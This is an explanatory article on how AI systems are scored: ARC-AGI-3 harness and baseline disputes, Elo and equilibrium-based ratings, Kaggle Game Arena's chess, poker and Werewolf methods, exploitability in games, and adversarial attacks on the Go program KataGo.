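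They traced this to two features of the official harness. First, it discarded all private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, that limit holds at most about 42 frames. An agent on a later level could easily have lost every frame from the tutorial.

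OpenAI then ran the public games through its own developer interface, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many *tokens*, the small units of text that models read and write. OpenAI attributes this to the model remembering its earlier conclusions instead of having to reconstruct them.

The later results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation well. Under the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, effort made hardly any difference, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. Presumably a model needs a great deal of thought per move only if it forgets its reasoning and has to recover its understanding of the game.

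The adapter was cheaper as well. Astra's best run with it cost $18,817, against $26,098 for the best run with the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, higher effort also lowered the bill, from $48,090 at medium to $26,098 at maximum, because the model finished games in fewer actions. (All of these runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.)

### The dispute over the neutral setup

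OpenAI complained that the official harness understated what its model could do. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning over a long conversation, and they run this way in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. A test that removes the reasoning after every move measures the model in a condition that its users would rarely meet. Both settings are ordinary options that any developer can turn on, and OpenAI did not design either one for ARC-AGI-3.

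ARC Prize's own principles give this some support. According to the paper, the benchmark is meant to measure systems that nobody has specially prepared for it, as the public can reach them through a general-purpose interface, and a company may run its own tools behind that interface. Retained reasoning seems to belong in the same category as those tools. The testing policy is also meant to give people and machines the same procedure, and the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

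ARC Prize answered that using a single setup without company-specific features makes scores comparable. If each company brings its own memory system, a difference between two scores may come from the memory systems rather than the models. An unrestricted harness can also contain much human problem-solving. ARC Prize released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. In a less extreme case, a university team's harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize took this as evidence that such gains do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

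That last argument works against harnesses tuned to particular games, but less well against retained reasoning. The September results came from semi-private games, which OpenAI's engineers had not seen, and the adapter raised the score by 37 points. If the gains came from strategies for the public games, they should have shrunk on the semi-private ones.

A better argument for the Standard harness is that it allows a model some memory. The model can write down information it will need later, and if it takes good notes, it should lose little when its private reasoning disappears. On this view, Astra's 62.7% correctly reflects a weakness in its note-taking. That weakness matters to someone comparing models from several companies under the same conditions, but much less to someone who plans to run the model inside OpenAI's products.

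The two sides have since moved closer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general-purpose settings open to all users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's policy is now to publish the two kinds of result separately and label each, though its list of results does not yet do so.

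The Decoder's headline claim shows why the labels matter. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is higher than the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but these scores do not settle which model was better at the games, because the first comes from the public games with OpenAI's harness and the second from the semi-private games with the official one. There was also disagreement about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

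### A model, a harness and a human baseline

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the model, the harness that determines what the model remembers, and the group of people who supplied the baseline. The 99.9% score required both a better model and better memory, although The Next Web's headline credits the harness alone. The article itself reports that OpenAI's models improved from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September under the standard setup. With reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, far below what GPT-6 Astra later achieved on the semi-private ones.

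The baseline has received less attention than the harness, but it can change a score just as much. Suppose the second-best human took 8 actions on a level and the median finisher took 12. An agent that also takes 12 would have scored 44% under the launch rule but scores 100% today.

The launch slogan of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI compared two different measures, as *momom2's Shortform* pointed out on LessWrong. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is an efficiency score that penalises every extra action. From the official gameplay logs, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the rule that applies to models. The gap at launch was still very wide, but by late July GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on the same games, only about ten points below the average tester.

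Because of the caps, a high score doesn't show how far ahead of people an agent is. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but no total score can exceed 100%.

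## How a rating in a competition is made

The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 gives every agent the same target, whoever else takes the test. Competition organisers have no such target and must turn a record of who beat whom into one number per agent. Most use the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, or a similar system.

### From results to ratings

The idea is to choose the ratings so that the gap between two players predicts how they will do against each other. If agents *i* and *j* have ratings *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the predicted chance that *i* wins is

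*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

In the Elo system, players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises this to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 10/11, or about 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a player that is 800 points ahead should win about 100 games for every one it loses.

After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

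new *R*ᵢ = old *R*ᵢ + *K* × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a step size, often 16 or 32. If *K* is 32 and an agent rated 1500 plays one rated 1700, the formula gives the lower-rated agent a 24% chance. If that agent wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and if it loses, it drops about 8. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

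Updating ratings after every game makes sense for people, whose strength changes over the years. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between games, so organisers can fit all the ratings at once from the complete results. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and it uses the same formula. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings settle when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An agent's record against one opponent therefore affects the ratings only through the totals, so many different tables of results produce identical ratings.

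The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. An Elo scale therefore has no natural zero. Game Arena's chess list uses its weakest model as the starting point, while Balduzzi and colleagues make the ratings add up to zero.

### When results run in a circle

Elo places all agents on a single scale, so if A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 50 ahead of C, A has to be 150 ahead of C. But in some games results are *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. An Elo fit gives all three moves the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, although paper always beats rock.

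Under Elo, each win rate corresponds to a rating lead, such as 382 points for 90%. Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results if and only if, for every three agents A, B and C, the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, the sum is 1,145 points.

Most real results are partly circular, and Balduzzi and colleagues use a theorem to separate the circular part from the rest. In an invented example, A leads B by 300 points, B leads C by 300, and A and C are even. Each agent's rating is its average lead over all three agents, counting itself as zero, so A gets 100, B gets 0 and C gets −100. The gaps between these ratings are the *transitive* part of the results, and the difference between the actual leads and these gaps is the *cyclic* part.

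| Pair | Lead in the results | Gap between ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| B over C | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| C over A | 0 | −200 | 200 |

The remainder is a perfect circle of 200 points a side. A leaderboard would show only the ratings, which predict that A beats C 76% of the time when in fact they split their games. (An ordinary Elo fit would space the agents about 86 points apart instead of 100, because it matches win totals and not average leads, but it has the same fault.)

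Balduzzi and colleagues found such a circle among Go programs. They fitted ratings to published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, and for an older program called Zen. The circle consisted of Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Observed win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
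|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The corrected version of Elo in the last column, described below, got all three right. Balduzzi and colleagues chose these three programs because earlier work had already found that they beat each other in a circle, so the table shows that Elo can fail badly in a serious game but doesn't show how often. Eight programs make at most 28 pairs, so a model with extra numbers for each program was bound to fit more closely.

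### How the pool changes a rating

Circular results also make ratings depend on how many agents of each kind take part. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every agent wins 90% of its games against one opponent and 10% against the other, so all three average 50% and get the same rating.

If three copies of B enter instead of one, A plays all three and C, and averages (3 × 90% + 10%) / 4, or 70%. C plays A and the three copies of B, and averages (90% + 3 × 10%) / 4, or 30%. Each copy of B still averages 50%. The extra copies move A to the top of the table and C to the bottom, although no agent plays differently.

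Elo doesn't correct for this. Ratings fitted to the larger pool put A about 240 points above C, which predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, but A actually wins 10% of the time. In a similar example with a single extra copy, Balduzzi and colleagues report that one agent gains 63 points and another loses 63.

Adding copies of B distorts the Elo ratings only when the results also form a circle. If the results were perfectly transitive, the copies would change the average win rates but not the fitted Elo gaps, because the formula accounts for each opponent's strength. This is an advantage of Elo over a plain average, and it means the pool matters most in games where styles of play beat one another in circles. Inexact copies can distort the ratings too. Several models from one company, trained in much the same way, may share a weakness that is then counted several times, even if nobody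 intended it.

### Ratings that allow for circles and copies

*Multidimensional Elo* deals with the circles. It keeps the ordinary rating and gives each agent two extra numbers, *x* and *y*. The predicted lead of *i* over *j* becomes

*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ + (*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ*y*ᵢ).

The numbers *x* and *y* are like coordinates on a map. In the 90% example, all three agents have a rating of zero and are evenly spaced around a circle: A at (21, 0), B at (−10.5, 18.2) and C at (−10.5, −18.2). The term in brackets is about 382 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, which is the lead that predicts 90%. More complicated patterns need further pairs of numbers. The added numbers improve predictions, but a leaderboard still has to rank the agents, and the ordinary rating *R* is still an average over whichever agents entered.

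*Nash averaging*, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, deals with the copies. It uses a game in which two people each pick an agent from the pool and score their agent's lead over the other's. They may pick at random, in any proportions. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither person can improve on alone. In this game, each choice in the pair is a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the most even one. Each agent's rating is its average lead against that mix.

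In the three-agent circle, the mix is one third of each, and every agent scores zero. With three copies of B, the copies share B's third and get one ninth each. A still meets some version of B as often as it meets C, so it still scores zero, and so do the others. This is correct, since none of them is better than the rest. If one agent beats all the others, the whole mix consists of that agent, and each of the others is scored by its deficit against it. Weak entrants then have no effect on the scores, however many there are.

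Nash averaging works only for two-player contests in which one side gains what the other loses. With more players, or with partly shared goals, a game can have many equilibria that give different scores, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in chatbot leaderboards, where users submit prompts and compare the answers of two models. It treats the comparison as a three-player game. One player picks the prompt and gains when the prompt separates the two models, a "king" picks a model to answer it, and a "rebel" picks another model to do better.

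To reach a single equilibrium, Liu and colleagues start from an even mix of all the choices and follow a path from there. But copies skew an even mix. If the choices are A and nine copies of B, the mix is 90% B. They therefore replace the usual measure of evenness with one that treats copies as a single choice. A model's *equilibrium rating* is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the other players keep their strategies.

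The paper also simulates what happens when developers keep adding whichever new model would get the top rating. Under Elo, the models came to specialise in the skill most common among the prompts, while under equilibrium ratings they stayed more varied. The simulated skills were invented and independent of each other, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence about any actual leaderboard.

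Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose one equilibrium. They use a looser kind, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws one choice for each player from a publicly known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player could do better on average by ignoring the referee and committing to one choice in advance. At an equilibrium, the average gain from committing to any given choice is therefore never above zero.

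The method finds a distribution that minimizes the largest of these gains, fixes the gains that can't go any lower, and repeats the search for the rest. The final gains are the ratings, and the best possible rating is zero. Several distributions may lead to the same gains, and therefore to the same ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the ratings always exist, are unique and don't change when somebody adds a copy.

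### What the repairs cost

Anyone can use two Elo ratings to work out how often each player should win. Ratings from the equilibrium methods can't be used this way, and the methods themselves determine which opponents or tasks count.

The clearest example comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who in 2018 re-averaged published scores for 20 players on 54 Atari video games. Most of the players were learning agents of the time, but the data also included a human, a random player and one that did nothing. After rescaling the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1, they set up a contest in which one side chose a mix of players and the other chose the mix of games that was hardest for that mix of players. The human tied with the best agents.

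"Re-evaluating Evaluation" concluded that the Atari collection leaned towards games that the agents of the day were good at, and that better-than-human performance on it had not yet been achieved. The human belonged in the equilibrium mix, so no agent did better than the human on the hardest weighting of the games. The human tied with the agents in the mix, but the mathematics guarantees that all members of the mix get the same score. These findings concern agents from 2018 and earlier and the balance of one collection of games, so they don't carry over to current models.

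The same example shows the main objection, which is that the equilibrium put weight only on a set of "core" games, so the others had no influence on the agents' scores. A reader would expect a score that covers 54 games to count all of them. Leaving some out is defensible, because a game that doesn't separate strong agents from one another adds little to the comparison. But which games are core depends on which agents are in the data, and a new agent might change the set.

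Balduzzi and colleagues also object that their own method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight the games differently. For example, a company that wants an agent for negotiation has no use for a weighting that favours mazes. The method also assumes an adversary who always picks the worst case, which is harsher than the conditions most agents face in use.

The equilibrium mix can also change abruptly. In one example with three agents, a slight change in the results shifts the whole mix onto one agent, and another agent's score drops from zero to the equivalent of 260 Elo points below zero. A leaderboard that changed this much after a few extra games would be hard to trust. These methods rate agents only against others in the pool, so an agent with a top score may still lose to an opponent built specifically to beat it.

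### How Kaggle Game Arena runs its matches

Game Arena, which Google DeepMind launched in August 2025 with Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, is the largest current example of language models rated by playing each other. It opened with a three-day chess exhibition, a knockout among eight models that OpenAI's o3 won. A knockout measures playing strength poorly because one bad match eliminates a model, so Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised a separate leaderboard from an all-play-all system, in which every model meets every other, with over a hundred matches per pair. The organisers ran fewer matches than promised. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes them as saying "40+ matches per pairing", and gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok 4.

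Poker and Werewolf followed in February 2026. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how all three work. At each turn, the harness gives the model a text description of the game and its history, and the model replies with one action. Each game has its own rating because the games differ in how much luck they involve and in what counts as doing well.

#### Chess

Each pair of models plays 40 games, and each model plays White in 20 of them because White has a small advantage. The model gets the position and the list of moves so far, but not a list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the harness replies only that the move is invalid. The model then has three more tries, and it loses the game if they are all illegal. Ratings come from a Bradley–Terry fit with draws counting as half a win.

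The models all tended to play the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the games tested only a narrow range of positions. The organisers added a second version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking changed little, so the repeated opening had probably not distorted the original results.

To estimate how the models would do against people, the organisers also play them against Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to several strengths. They warn that the estimates are less reliable for models whose strength falls outside that range.

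#### Poker

The poker game is Texas hold'em for two players with no limit on bets. Luck is a much bigger problem here than in chess, and the organisers reduce it by dealing every series of 100 hands twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped the second time. If one model gets better cards in the first series, its opponent gets them in the second. This doesn't remove luck entirely, because the models make different choices in the two series, so the hands play out differently.

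Each model sees the full history of the series, including the opponent's cards after every hand, so it can try to learn the opponent's habits. A model that chooses an illegal action may try again. If its second choice is also illegal, the harness checks on its behalf when checking is allowed and otherwise folds. Each pair plays 20,000 hands, and a model's score is the average number of big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) it wins per 100 hands.

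That score depends heavily on the pool of opponents. Among the ten models in the published results, GPT-5.2 came first with 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, followed by o3 with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1. GPT-5 mini came last with a loss of 94.9, equal to about two thirds of all the winnings in the table. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Grok 4 would probably not have come third in a pool without GPT-5 mini.

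A single number also can't show surprising results in individual pairings. GPT-5 mini, far behind all the others in total, won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Since the ranking uses the size of the wins and not their number, this doesn't prove that the results are circular, but it does show that the order of the table is a poor guide to any one match.

#### Werewolf

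Eight models play Werewolf by talking to each other. Two are secretly werewolves. The other six are a Seer, who can learn players' roles, a Doctor, who can protect someone, and four ordinary villagers. Together, these six try to work out whom to vote out. A model that keeps producing replies the software can't read forfeits its turn.

A plain win rate would be misleading here because a model's chances of winning depend on the role it draws and on its teammates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the game-theoretic approach of Liu and colleagues and estimate each model's contribution in each role separately, based on 31,472 games. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest totals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, and GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

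### The 2026 standings

These poker and Werewolf results are for models that Google selected in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), which announced the new games that month, named Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders in both chess and Werewolf. But Gemini 3 Pro finished eighth of ten in poker. It was also the most cautious player, choosing to put money into 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2. A model's rating in one game is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in another, even when the same company runs the matches.

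By November, the platform had grown to 39 models and ten games, which did not include Werewolf. A full set of all-play-all matches would have cost $3.8 million, which was too expensive, so the platform switched to a method that Plomecka and colleagues describe. Every pair starts with the same quota of games, and the software begins cutting that quota once one model is judged stronger with more than 95% confidence. Models within 40 points of each other used 96% of their quota on average, while those at least 500 points apart used 16%. In all, the models played 147,015 games instead of 384,200.

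The organisers tested this on an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played in full. With only 1,462 of the 6,120 games, the scheduler found the same top five in every run, while spreading that number of games evenly did so in 55% of runs. However, the confidence comes from fitted ratings, which assume that strength is transitive. If a much lower-rated model consistently beat a higher-rated one, the scheduler might stop their games early and collect little evidence of the exception.

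As in poker, the organisers try to cancel the advantage of position by running games twice from the same starting conditions, with the roles reversed. This matters in several of the new games. In Dark Hex, a version of Hex in which players can't see each other's stones, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games.

The combined leaderboard fits one Elo rating per model to all ten games and gives each game equal weight. The five highest-rated models overall, in chess and in checkers were:

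| Place | All ten games | Chess | Checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 424 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,648 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,375 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon, 361 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1,459 | GPT-6 Astra, 1,328 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2, 356 | GPT-6 Astra, 1,437 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,319 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra, 313 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1,399 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1,231 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5, 284 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,372 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1,199 |

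Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly in front, but its overall lead of 63 points over Gemini 4 Argon predicts it would win only 59% of their games. The order behind it is less certain, since the margins of error for second and third place overlap in all three columns. The margins account for luck in the games these models played, but not for how the results might change with different opponents.

The columns also have very different ranges. The strongest and weakest models are 1,648 points apart in chess but 346 apart on the combined list, where the weakest has about a 12% chance against the strongest. Mixing the games pulls the ratings together because chess has no dice or hidden cards, and a model far behind in chess may be good at something else.

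New models keep arriving, so the organisers keep the scale of the combined list steady by fixing the average rating of 15 models whose entries have not changed. Individual ratings still move. For example, GPT-5.5 led an earlier list of 23 models with 311 points but had 284 on the list of 39. A rating can fall like this because the model faces new opponents or because it is re-tested under a new harness, as eight of the original models were.

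A combined rating can hide differences in how well two models play particular games. On the earlier list, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243, which predicts an even match. But when they played each other, Opus 5 came out ahead in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker, by 118 matches to 82, and at bargaining.

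## Beating the known opponents and resisting new ones

An agent can finish first in a tournament and still lose almost every game to an opponent later built to beat it, while an agent that no opponent can beat on average may finish in the middle of the table.

### Best response and exploitability

Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and let *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*) again be agent *a*'s average result against opponent *b*. A *best response* to *a* is an opponent that makes this average as low as possible. *Exploitability* is the distance between that lowest average and the minimax value *v*, the result that perfect play guarantees:

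exploitability of *a* = *v* − min over *b* of *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*).

It is never negative, because no agent can guarantee more than *v*, and it is zero only for an agent that guarantees exactly *v*.

Many games favour one seat, such as the dealer's in poker, so *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages exploitability over the seats. With the agent's strategy in every seat, researchers replace it in one seat with a best response and measure how much that seat's result improves. They repeat this for each seat and average the improvements. With two players, an advantage for one seat is an equal disadvantage for the other, so the two cancel and researchers can compute exploitability without knowing *v*.

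Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors by throwing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the possible replies earn, per round:

- always paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25
- always rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0
- always scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

Paper is the best response to the rock-leaning player, and since *v* is 0, that player has an exploitability of 0.25. The even mixture of all three throws earns 0 on average against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0.

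Always playing paper wins a tournament among these three strategies, although it is easy to beat after a few rounds. The last column shows the results when a player who always plays scissors joins.

| Player | Exploitability | Total with three players | Total with four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock-leaning | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 1 | (not entered) | 0.75 |

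The paper player falls from first place to last without changing its play. The even mixture, which is perfect play, wins neither tournament.

An agent can also compromise. If it starts from the even mixture and moves 10 percentage points from scissors to paper, it wins an average of 0.05 a round against the rock-leaning player and loses an average of at most 0.1 a round against any opponent.

Contest organisers have long known that playing rock-paper-scissors perfectly, which means playing at random, is a poor way to win. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) announced a contest for rock-paper-scissors programs and refused random entries because they were "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of a similar online contest, random play won about 50% of matches, while the top entries won 80% to 90%.

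### A benchmark that measures both

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned 43 programs from Billings's contests into a benchmark. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and one that follows the digits of pi. Each game lasts 1,000 throws, so a good program has time to work out its opponent's habits, but it may reveal its own in the process.

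The benchmark records an agent's average result against the 43 programs and its average loss to the program that beats it by the most. Subtracting that loss from the average result gives a combined score.

| Agent | Average result | Worst loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second contest | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 | 247 |
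| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| ContRM | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Random program | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 9 | −9 |

Random play comes 27th of the 43 programs by average result and 17th by combined score. Its worst loss should be zero, but the largest of 43 slightly noisy averages is usually a little higher. Q-learning, a standard method that learned here by playing a copy of itself, ended up much like random play, in that it was hard to beat but won nothing. When it could remember only one previous throw instead of ten, it lost to the pool by an average of 531.

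ContRM did better by adjusting its play during the game, comparing its choices with simple rules such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Chinchilla had no training on the game. The harness gave it the throws so far, prompted it to predict the opponent's next one, and played the throw that would beat the prediction.

PopRL had the best result of any learning agent, but it trained against the same 43 programs it was tested on. In a stricter experiment, Lanctot and colleagues trained an agent against 33 of these programs and tested it on the other ten. It won an average of 120 to 130 points a game, compared with about 220 for an agent that had trained against every program it was tested on.

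The worst loss to a member of the pool only roughly approximates exploitability. When the researchers trained new opponents against each of the 43 programs, the best of these won 420 a game on average, compared with 316 for the most successful opponents in the pool. The gap is larger for Chinchilla. Its harness always played the counter to the model's top prediction, so anyone running a copy of the model could have predicted every throw and won all 1,000. Chinchilla's exploitability was therefore 1,000, but its worst loss in the table is 46 because no program in the pool had a copy.

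*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested language models at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see each model's probabilities for its next throw and countered the most likely one. Models with the additional training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant did worse than models without it, apparently because they favoured one throw more strongly.

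Language models can also write a complete playing program in advance. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs to beat a growing collection of its earlier ones. The best single program averaged 238 against the 43 contest programs, which would have placed it between second and third. The most powerful search method reduced the worst loss to 25 but averaged only 50, probably because it focused on strong opponents and gained little by learning to exploit weak ones. Without information about opponents, the model wrote programs that averaged 135 but lost to one contest program by 614.

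### Limit hold'em: almost nothing left to exploit

Researchers have computed a strategy with close to zero exploitability for heads-up limit hold'em, a poker game that people play for money. It is Texas hold'em for two players with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, if situations that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards count as one.

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) used CFR+, a method in which two strategies improve by playing each other. After each pass through the game, the program calculates how much better it would have done at each decision by choosing another action. It adds up these amounts, called regrets, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. If a total falls below zero, the program resets it to zero, so it can quickly return to an action that once looked bad if that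 action starts to help. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers.

The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. To show how little this is, Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who plays the best response without mistakes for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The opponent should finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but luck typically moves the total by about 39,000 in either direction.

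"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls a game "essentially" weakly solved when luck can hide the strategy's flaw over a lifetime of play at least one time in 20. The paper's strategy meets that standard. The same calculation puts the dealer's advantage at between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, roughly 90 times the strategy's exploitability.

### Earning more than perfect play

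In poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, a near-perfect player profits from weak opponents, because many of their mistakes cost them money whatever the other player does. It may still earn less than a player who looks for those mistakes.

Hennes and colleagues measured the difference in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game used in research. They played matches of 100 hands against an almost perfect CFR+ strategy, a player who always calls, and one who folds whenever possible. The programs that Gemini wrote under the strongest search method won an average of 49.3 per match against these three, while a copy of the CFR+ strategy won 39.8. Most of the difference came from the player who always calls, who lost 110 per match to Gemini's programs and 62 to CFR+. But the programs lost an average of 4.4 to CFR+. This loss doesn't measure their full exploitability, because CFR+ plays a fixed strategy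 that isn't tailored to exploit them.

Another approach is to play safely until an opponent shows a weakness. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that keeps a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind a hand from a set of flawed players. A similar agent with neither the record nor the training against flawed players won about 0.5. The new agent did about equally well against flawed players it had not met in training, and it played equilibrium opponents no worse than before.

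Some designers choose not to pursue these extra winnings. *Obscuro* is a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a position in which Obscuro chose a gamble that wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent. This was probably the best move against a perfect player, but a weak player would probably have lost a slower endgame. The designers wanted equilibrium play, so Obscuro doesn't adjust to the opponent's strength.

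### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is too large to compute a best response, but researchers can train an agent to look for one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing itself. The attacker instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's neural network, which it could do on any position but without access to the weights. As its win rate rose, the attacker moved from an early, weak version of KataGo to stronger versions, and then to opponents that searched more deeply.

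The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture.

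KataGo's search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take KataGo more than an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

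The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player in general and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. A single Elo rating per player cannot represent these circular results.

People can also use the trick without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

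#### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after the attacker had more training, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a *transformer*, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network type caused the weakness. New attackers that build rings beat all three defences in a large share of games.

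| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work it led. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't need a ring of stones. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

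The defences made attacks harder, and it was easy to protect KataGo from an attack it had already seen. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous attacker at 256 visits. But a slightly different ring worked again. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

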